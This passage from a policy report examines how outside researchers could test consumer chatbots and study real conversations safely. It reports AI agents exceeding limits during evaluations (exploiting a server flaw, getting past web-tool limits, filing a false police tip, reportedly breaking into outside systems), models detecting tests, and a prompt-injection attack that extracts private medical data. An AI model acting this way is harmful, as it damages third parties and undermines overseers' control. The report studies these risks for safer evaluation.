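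In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the hope of future access can influence what an evaluator reports today, and that the forum's own independence standard cannot prevent this. Transluce could face this pressure because it will write its first report while still settling with OpenAI the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, and its openness about the terms makes this easier for others to judge. A researcher with a legal right to access would face less of this pressure.

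For consumer safety, the bigger problem is that none of this work tests how a chatbot app treats a distressed teenager. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's report on Anthropic concerns the pace of AI research. Even the letter's terms would leave a gap, because the exception for customers' sensitive data could cover the real conversations that researchers would need to study. The signatories describe hosted evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

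### When a government asks companies to withhold access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the safety of AI models, has typically tested new models before their release. It needs the companies' cooperation to do this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary.

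On 22 September 2026, ten days after Altman's pledge, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico, citing unnamed sources, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request, telling Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

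The account relies largely on anonymous sources, and the reported request was for a delay, not a permanent refusal. Early access lets testers report problems before the public encounters them, and a delay past the release date removes that benefit. The institute could presumably still test the public versions.

The episode also shows that voluntary access can fail even when a company is willing to give it. The institute had government backing, expert staff and an established relationship with both companies, yet it reportedly lost its early access at another government's request. A university team would have far less influence. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request, though it might also have left them with contradictory demands from two governments.

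## What would a research API and a test environment have to contain?

Scholars at Stanford HAI (2025), Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin have proposed a simple research API. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration on mental health chatbots, they recommended that policymakers require developers to provide API endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) for user-facing models. Researchers already automate tests through the developer API. These endpoints would let them do the same with the version that ordinary users talk to.

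The recommendation is one paragraph long and leaves the design open. An endpoint that returned only the app's replies would be a big improvement. For a researcher studying the suicidal 15-year-old, the company would also have to build in ways to set the account's age, repeat the test next month and find out why the chatbot failed to mention a crisis line.

### The components

| What the company provides | Question it helps answer |
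|---|---|
| The full product layer, including banners and warnings on the screen | What would a user have seen? |
| Pinned versions and notices of changes | Did the company's fix work, or did something else change? |
| Test accounts with a set age and memory | Do the protections for children work once they are on? |
| Long simulated conversations that researchers can pause and edit | Do replies get worse over time, and why? |
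| A log of which safeguard acted on each message | Which part of the product failed? |
| Higher rate limits | How rare is the failure? |

To show what a user would have seen, the API has to process each message with the app's hidden instructions, memory and filters, and return the reply along with anything the app displays around it. An API that returned only the model's text could miss a crisis banner or a "take a break" message.

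Version pinning has to cover all of these parts. If a company froze the model but kept editing the hidden instructions, two tests run a month apart would still cover different products. Pinned versions also have to stay available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders need continued access to superseded models to replicate earlier results. If companies had retired their pinned versions after six months, no other team could have checked the comparison by Cantor and colleagues, which took seven months to appear.

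Companies will keep updating the live product, and researchers need to know when they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a chatbot, the company could send researchers a dated notice of every change to the model, instructions or filters. Researchers would then rerun the same small set of conversations on each new version.

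Researchers need two kinds of test account to study a platform's protections for teenagers. An account that the company has set to age 15 shows how well the protections work. An account with no set age, on which a simulated teenager chats about homework, shows whether the company's age prediction would switch them on. Researchers also need to be able to write the account's memory themselves, for example by adding a note that the user mentioned an overdose three weeks ago, and to wipe it between runs so that one test doesn't affect the next.

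In long simulated conversations, a second AI model usually plays the user. The test environment should let researchers save a conversation partway through and restart it from there. They could then run the first 60 messages once and try 300 different continuations, or rewrite one of the chatbot's earlier replies and see whether the next one improves. Wei and colleagues lacked this control in their study of dependence. A clock that researchers can move forward would let them resume a conversation "the next day" without waiting.

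The safeguard log would record which model answered each message, what the app added from memory, how each filter scored the text and what the filter did. Suppose the chatbot again responds to the sentence about disappearing by returning to chemistry. The log might show that a filter scored the sentence just below the level at which it acts, in which case the company could lower that level, or that no filter checked the sentence. Researchers should also be able to switch off one safeguard at a time to measure how much each contributes. Detailed filter scores would help people trying to evade the filters, so a company would have some reason to restrict the scores to approved researchers.

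### What carries over from dangerous-capability tests

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of outside access in much more detail than the Stanford proposal does. But they designed these levels for a different purpose, testing whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, usually before the company releases it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
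|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and replies, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, a switch for the filters | Hidden instructions, a list of safeguards and how well the filters perform, an outline of the training data | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Level 1, plus further training of the model, control over how it picks words, the probabilities behind its replies, the filters' response to each message | Level 1, plus the settings the model runs with and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
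| 3 | Level 2, plus full access to the model's internal workings and to the filters | Level 2, plus full internal test reports, filter thresholds and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 days as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had less, including one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 days, but Apollo Research has since had four months at OpenAI.

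Some of this access would be nearly useless for studying consumer harms. Versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further help researchers test for dangerous capabilities, because the product's guardrails make it harder to find the worst that a model can do. They don't help much in studying how a chatbot treats teenagers, because that requires testing the guardrails in the version teenagers use.

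Other parts transfer directly. To explain almost any failure in an app, researchers need the hidden instructions, the filter switch, the filters' response to each message and the run settings. Two of these appear only at level 2, but a research API for consumer products should include them from the start. The probabilities behind each reply are less valuable because they can show that a model came close to choosing one bad word, but a mishandled crisis usually unfolds over hundreds of words.

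The three levels don't cover age settings, memory, parental alerts or banners, and the time limits are designed for a single evaluation. Dependence on a companion app develops over months, while the company keeps changing the app. Twenty days would be enough for one well-prepared study, but researchers need standing access to follow a product through its updates.

### Why single tries mislead

The need for so many runs is clearest on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used those answers to estimate how often the model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions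 four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 looks only slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 16 tries, the gap is 29 percentage points.

The distribution of errors matters as much as their number. If Astra's errors had been random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been 0.978 to the 16th power, or 70%. The actual figure was much higher because Astra kept getting the same questions wrong. It failed 2.2% of single tries, and it would have failed 2.1% of the questions four times in a row.

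A researcher who reports only a chatbot's average failure rate can't tell whether it mishandles suicidal users' messages at random or always fails on the same ones. If it mishandles a random 2%, anyone who confides in it often will eventually get a bad reply, and the chance of at least one is about 50% after 35 such messages. If it always mishandles the same 2%, some users will get a bad reply every time and others never will.

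Repeating one wording many times doesn't solve this. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had exactly one faulty question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would have a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was unreliable in much the same way. Ramaswamy and colleagues could make it disappear by adding normal laboratory results.

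The percentages are weak evidence about crises, because Kelly and colleagues asked isolated questions without hidden instructions and kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But they found that Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when they reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering. An app may set that amount without telling the user, so a pinned version has to keep it constant too.

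### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know how a chatbot treats suicidal users at three ages (13, 15 and 35), with memory on or off, in short conversations (10 user messages) and long ones (100). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. With 300 runs of each, the team needs 3,600 conversations, containing 198,000 user messages in total.

Typing the study's messages at half a minute each would take 1,650 hours, or 41 working weeks. Software running 100 conversations at once, at 15 seconds per exchange, would finish in a little over eight hours, but only if the company raised its rate limits. At the pace Wang and colleagues kept, the study would take 165 days.

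The cost depends mostly on how much text the models read. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often slightly shorter than a word. This estimate assumes that each message and its reply total 300 tokens, and that hidden instructions and memory add 2,000. The model rereads the whole conversation before every reply, so it reads about 1.7 million tokens in a 100-message conversation, although the finished transcript has only 30,000. Across the study, it reads 3.1 billion tokens and writes 50 million.

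Nobody sells a research API of this kind, so it has no market price. At an assumed $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the chatbot's side would cost about $6,700. The model playing the user reads nearly as much, and a third model that grades each transcript once adds very little. The total would be about $13,000. Typing the conversations by hand at $25 an hour would cost $41,000.

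The study's total cost is proportional to the model's prices, which vary widely. Many developers discount text that their model has just read, which would lower the cost a lot, but hidden reasoning could raise it. At the highest settings that Kelly and colleagues tested, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens of reasoning per answer and Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775. The larger figure would add about $27,000 to the study's cost.

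| Runs per condition | Conversations | Approximate cost | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,600 | $13,000 | With no failures, a rate below about 1% |
| 1,140 | 13,680 | $50,000 | The difference between a 2% and a 4% rate |
| 3,000 | 36,000 | $130,000 | With no failures, a rate below about 0.1% |

The first and last rows follow from one formula. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. So ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many runs.

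Comparing two conditions takes more runs than people tend to expect. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% and the chance of a false alarm at 5%. For rates of 2% and 4%, the result is about 1,140 runs per condition. With only 300, the team would have about a 30% chance of detecting that one condition was twice as dangerous as the other.

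The team can get more from the original study of 3,600 conversations by combining conditions. Memory is on in 1,800 conversations and off in the other 1,800, which is enough to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate, provided that memory has much the same effect at every age and length. The team should also decide in advance which comparisons to make, because twelve conditions make 66 possible pairs, and about three of those would look different by chance alone.

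These figures all assume independent runs, but 300 repeats of one script are not independent evidence about suicidal teenagers in general. They measure the failure rate on that script very well but provide almost no information about the failure rate on other scripts. The effective sample size is *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per script and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same script. If *ρ* is 0.2, 300 runs of one script are equivalent to about 5 independent conversations, and 10 runs each of 30 scripts are equivalent to about 107. Running 300 different scripts once each gives the full 300, but the team then can't tell a consistent failure from an occasional one. A sensible design would use many scripts and repeat each a few times.

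Grading is another source of error. The AI grader that Cantor and colleagues used matched human raters about 96% of the time, which is good but too low for rare failures. If 1% of the 3,600 conversations go wrong, there are 36 real failures. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations would add 71 false alarms. Clinicians would have to read every flagged transcript, about 107 if the grader catches all the real failures, and a sample of the rest to check for any it missed.

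### Keeping tests away from the real world

Many chatbots can now search the web, fill in forms and send messages, so a test that simulates a crisis can have real consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

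In one incident, a harmless-looking test went wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and performing them. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police nine days later.

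Anthropic's instructions had forbidden Claude to open or log into accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A test environment shouldn't depend on a list of forbidden actions, because it is hard to list every action that might do harm. It should block all outside connections and provide safe substitutes for the ones a test needs. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

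For the simulated 15-year-old, the substitutes would include recorded copies of webpages, an inbox that receives the alerts meant for parents, and a dummy queue in place of the staff who review emergencies. The company would also have to keep the test conversations out of its training data and usage statistics. Otherwise, 3,600 simulated crises could distort its estimate of how many users are in danger.

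Someone also has to test whether the environment can contain the model. ABC News also reports three earlier incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into the systems of three organisations. University teams are unlikely to build more secure environments than professional evaluators do, so there is an argument for having the company run the environment and researchers send their tests to it.

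### Would the results hold for the real product?

Every substitute used to isolate the copy makes it less like the live product. For example, a chatbot that would normally look up a nearby clinic can search only recorded pages. The company might also update the app but not the copy, or give the copy more reasoning time than the app gets.

Researchers can check for this by running some of the same scripts on ordinary accounts that the company can't identify. Common behaviours are better for this comparison than rare failures, since telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one would again take 1,140 conversations each on the copy and the live app. If the copy gives a crisis line number in 60% of conversations and the live app does so in 50%, about 385 conversations on each would usually reveal the difference. At 10 messages per conversation, typing the messages into the live app would take 32 hours.

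This check doesn't work for children's accounts, which adult researchers can't open without lying about their age. The company could instead record the exact configuration of the copy and of its live teenage accounts, and let a regulator or auditor confirm that they match. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with automated monitoring for configuration drift. A good match on adult accounts would give some reassurance about the children's version, but it wouldn't check the settings that differ between the two, which are the ones in question.

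A faithful copy may still behave differently under test. The company could route research traffic to a more careful configuration, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Researchers could detect this by running the same scripts through ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as theirs. That comparison would miss a model that responds to the script itself as artificial, because the script is the same in both settings. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite experiments on blackmail by AI agents in which models distinguished tests from real use. Researchers can probe for this by making the scripts messier, with typing errors, changes of subject and a crisis that comes up an hour into a homework session. If the failure rate rises as the scripts become more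 natural, the original figure was too low.

The simulated users are probably the weakest part of the test environment. Stanford HAI cautions that nobody yet knows how well simulated patients reproduce human responses. Results may reflect the quirks of the model playing the patient, and the test may miss cues that lead to harm in real people. For example, an AI playing a teenager might write in full sentences and accept good advice more readily than a real teenager would.

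Researchers can check a simulated user by having two or three different models play the role. If the failure rate changes a lot between models, it depends on the model playing the user as well as the chatbot. Researchers can also replay real conversations from volunteers up to the critical message and let the chatbot answer. The user's messages are then genuine, but the test can assess only the chatbot's next reply, because the volunteer might have responded to it differently than to the original. Even a perfect simulation could show that the chatbot failed to mention a crisis line, but not whether that failure harmed anyone.

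### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu make a more fundamental objection. They argue that no behavioural test can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Running the test more times would not distinguish the two.

They limit the argument to claims of this kind. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some capability, or to put bounds on its biases and robustness. Researchers can answer most questions about consumer harm with such tests. For example, they can measure how often a chatbot mishandles a conversation with a suicidal teenager without knowing what goes on inside the model.

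The objection does apply to some claims that companies might make about their products. Suppose the maker of a companion app claims that its characters don't tend to make users dependent. Researchers could count how often a character discourages a user from seeing friends. A low count would be encouraging, but it couldn't rule out a tendency that appears only after months of use, or only with users who seem lonely. To say more, the researchers would need documents about how the company trained the model, or level 3 access to its internal workings.

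Internal access has shown some promise. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study that used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios of concealment, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent testers generally lack the access to use them. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that the science of interpreting models is not yet mature enough to suffice on its own. It seems reasonable for a law on consumer products to require access to the product layer now and to reserve internal access for the few claims that depend on it.

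Their argument also weakens good results more than bad ones. If a chatbot encourages a simulated 15-year-old to keep a suicide plan secret, the failure is real whatever the model's objectives are, and the company can start looking for the cause. Three thousand conversations without a failure are weaker evidence than the 0.1% figure implies, because that figure applies only if the chatbot would treat a real teenager the same way.

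## How could researchers study real conversations without exposing users?

Researchers can use simulated users to measure how often a chatbot fails, but they need records of real use to find out how many people have conversations like the simulated ones, who those people are, and how months of use affect them.

One record of real conversations became partly public after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised the family's lawyers, summarised the court filings in 2026. According to the filings, Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to rely on it as a confidant over the following months. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. A researcher could now write a simulated user with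 a similar history, but would not have had these details without the lawsuit.

Real records would also let researchers check whether simulated teenagers write like real ones, and see how a chatbot behaves when there is no test for it to detect.

### The chat logs of 19 people

Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, tested chatbots with invented mental health prompts and became convinced that simulations weren't enough, according to Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). Moore, Anthis and colleagues then studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Some participants uploaded their logs through an online survey the team publicised. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed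 identifying details before passing the logs on.

The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model then checked every message against them. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time. Two researchers read every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

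Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. The chatbots' responses to people in crisis were inconsistent:

| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | To violent thoughts (82 messages) |
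|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66% | 60% |
| Discouraged the act or pointed to help | 56% | 17% |
| Encouraged or assisted the act | 10% | 33% |

The last figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 17% in one passage and 33% in others.

Logs this long also let researchers study how delusions build up. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled how each delusional message changed the odds of another. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This evidence concerns the order of events and can't prove that the chatbot caused anyone's beliefs. An experiment could, but Mehta and colleagues considered one unethical.

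These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so every remaining log contained some. Nobody knows how many users had similar conversations without harm. A bigger collection of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. The Human Line Project has almost 450 stories, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, but people chose to submit those too. The sample also provides little evidence about children, since only four participants gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55.

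### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI has data on all ChatGPT users, which Moore and colleagues lacked, so it can estimate how common a problem is. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap.

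OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 users express suicidal intent in a given week, a detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 other people will report 150 cases, or 0.15%. If the true number is 300, a detector that misses half the cases and wrongly flags nobody will also report 150. Unless the company corrects for such errors, it could publish the same figure whether the true number is 100 or 300.

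Outsiders could tell the two situations apart only by looking at people the detector did not flag. Among 10,000 such users, they would expect to find about 2 missed cases in the first situation and 15 in the second, so they would have to examine the conversations of thousands of people who never mentioned suicide.

Researchers would also need OpenAI's definitions, its detector, and clinicians' judgments on a random sample of flagged conversations. The post includes none of these. It also doesn't break down the 1.2 million by age, so readers can't tell how many were teenagers. Judging the replies is even harder, because OpenAI's own clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

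### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose a user writes: "I'm the only music teacher on the island, my twins start school in September, and the head suspended me for reporting the asbestos." A program that deletes names, addresses and phone numbers would leave this message unchanged. Any neighbour could identify the teacher, and so could a stranger who had read a local news story about the suspension. If the same chat history includes a question about antidepressants, anyone who identified the teacher would learn about that too. Deleting the references to the island, the twins and the asbestos would protect the teacher, but it would also remove the reasons for the teacher's distress.

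AI has made it quick and cheap to identify people from redacted text. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews in which professionals described their use of AI, with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and matched six to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

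Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, because nobody outside Anthropic knew the true identities of the original interviewees. They then took a sample of the artificial interviews whose subjects AI systems could identify, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the person in 85% of them. These people had all publicised themselves online, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary users. A typical 15-year-old has a smaller public record, but classmates might recognise them from details that aren't online.

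Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of messages. After they removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, an AI model could still infer users' country and gender fairly well, scoring 0.86 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was much worse at inferring age and misidentified half of the women as men, so this kind of inference can expose some users and create false profiles of others.

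### Four ways to share the records

| Method | Who can read the conversations? | Can it give a rate? | Can it follow someone for months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation by users | Researchers | Not reliably, because donors choose themselves | Yes |
| Aggregate statistics | An AI model | Yes, if the model classifies accurately | Not in the one pilot so far |
| Analysis in a secure facility | Approved researchers, on the company's systems | Yes | Yes, if the company links each user's conversations |
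| Sample stripped of identifying details | Researchers, on their own systems | Yes, if the sample is random | Only if the company links them |

Users can donate their chat histories to researchers without the company's permission. EU data protection law gives people a right to their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect full ChatGPT histories. But most people don't take part. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate data, but only a third of those managed to do so. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 ChatGPT users completed the study and donated their histories.

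Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate their chats if they had lower well-being and disclosed more to the chatbot. A harm rate based on donors could therefore be too high. Researchers can correct statistically only for differences they have measured. Teenagers would usually need a parent's permission to donate, and those who confide in a chatbot instead of a parent are unlikely to ask for it.

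The main privacy risk is that donors hand over everything at once and may not be able to take it back. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the team told donors in the consent form that it could not delete their histories later because, to protect their identities, it kept no link between each person and the data.

Researchers can work from aggregate statistics without seeing any conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only categories and their sizes. Anthropic could review their write-ups for privacy, confidential information, misuse risks and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish unflattering results.

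Nobody can read the conversations to catch Claude's mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to find a problem in every conversation when given a question that assumes there is one. It recommends using fixed categories rather than Claude's own descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Anthropic drops groups below a minimum size, which protects users but could hide a rare harm. The pilot didn't follow users over time, and Anthropic chose partners it already knew.

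Privacy researchers disagree about how safe the method is. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's tool. The researchers planted chats designed to be grouped with a target's, containing hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the group's description. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of artificial target chats.

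Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the live system, because an outsider wouldn't know which weeks a study covers and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers or their acquaintances might know the study's design. They want formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on how much one person's chat can affect the published result. Researchers usually provide these by adding random noise, which affects small counts most, such as counts of rare harms.

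In a secure facility, approved researchers run their own analyses on the company's systems, and only checked results leave. They could read enough conversations to measure a detector's errors, including the unflagged conversations needed to test OpenAI's estimate. Moore and colleagues similarly want companies to share records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. This access still risks users' privacy, because a few more people could read intimate material or a released result could contain too much detail. Researchers also couldn't see any data the company didn't load into the system, so someone independent would have to check that the data are complete.

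A sample of conversations stripped of identifying details gives researchers the most freedom, because they can reanalyse it with new methods and other teams can check their work. It is also the riskiest option. Nobody can recall copies once they exist, and the tools for identifying people keep improving. Deleting details such as age and place also makes it harder to find out which people a chatbot harms.

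### A shared system, and the one-user argument

The Center for Humane Technology proposes combining two of these routes. AI companies would build a shared query system so that researchers could put the same question to several companies and compare the answers. Users could also donate their histories to trusted researchers "at the push of a button". The nonprofit wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across sessions and relate the transcripts to information such as health or loneliness scores. That would fill a gap in every method here, since logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app.

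The nonprofit's proposal is modeled on two systems in medicine. The UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers study their data. In the US drug regulator's Sentinel system, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in queries and receive only the results. The proposal depends on companies volunteering, and the nonprofit acknowledges that they may not. A law could require them to take part, and the EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms.

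Masiello argues that chatbot data should be easier to share than social media data because a chatbot conversation involves only the user. A social media record includes other people's posts and messages, which one user's consent doesn't cover.

A chatbot user can donate both sides of a conversation without needing friends to take part, which is a practical advantage over donating social network data. But *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* warns that donated archives may contain information about people who are not in the study. A teenager might paste in a friend's messages, describe a mother's drinking or ask whether a named teacher's behaviour is normal, and none of these people agreed to share that information. Researchers should therefore screen out other people's details before the data leave the donor's device. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, donors had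 a browser tool for reviewing and redacting their logs before submitting them.

### The privacy objection

OpenAI made the fullest case against sharing conversations while defending a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their finances. The users had no part in the dispute, and by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the conversations were relevant. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations and hand over only those.

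National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge rejected the objection and upheld the order in January 2026. The judge found three safeguards sufficient: reducing the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting use of the data by court order. The judge also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls that limit copying and printing.

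The ruling shows that a court can find large-scale disclosure proportionate, but it is weak evidence that disclosure is safe. It covered disclosure to lawyers and consultants who face penalties for misusing the data, and the re-identification studies give good reason to doubt the second safeguard. A law that let many research teams hold copies would need stronger protections than the court required.

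A second reply is that the companies created the risk. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the user whose conversation a stranger might read.

Researchers could answer most safety questions without receiving transcripts in bulk. OpenAI already analyses real conversations to produce its weekly estimate, so it could report the same counts by age group without exposing anyone further. It has also offered to run targeted searches, which would reduce exposure but find only conversations that match the company's search terms. They would miss a teenager who describes suicide in euphemisms, and outsiders couldn't tell how many such cases there were. To estimate that number,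 researchers would still need to read a limited random sample of conversations, preferably in a secure facility.

Privacy technology may eventually settle part of this dispute. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would detect safety problems and pass only the most serious to human reviewers. This would protect users from hackers and courts as well as researchers, but it would also rule out most stripped samples and secure facilities. Outside researchers would be left with donated histories and the counts from OpenAI's own detectors. They could test those detectors on simulated or donated conversations, but could not draw a random sample of real ones to find out what the detectors miss.

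## What do online platform laws give researchers, and have they worked?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can obtain internal data from a very large platform without its consent if a national regulator approves their request. Lawmakers designed Article 40, which grants this right, for social networks and online shops, but from January 2027 it will also apply to ChatGPT. Researchers studying the case of the suicidal 15-year-old might then be able to find out how many such conversations take place. It is much less clear that they could use Article 40 to test the chatbot, and the procedure has been slow even for social media.

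### How a researcher gets internal data

A researcher who wants internal data applies to a regulator, not to the company. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the public authority that enforces the DSA there, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the application. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services the EU had designated by autumn 2025, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Researchers can also file with their own country's coordinator, which gives a non-binding opinion and forwards the application.

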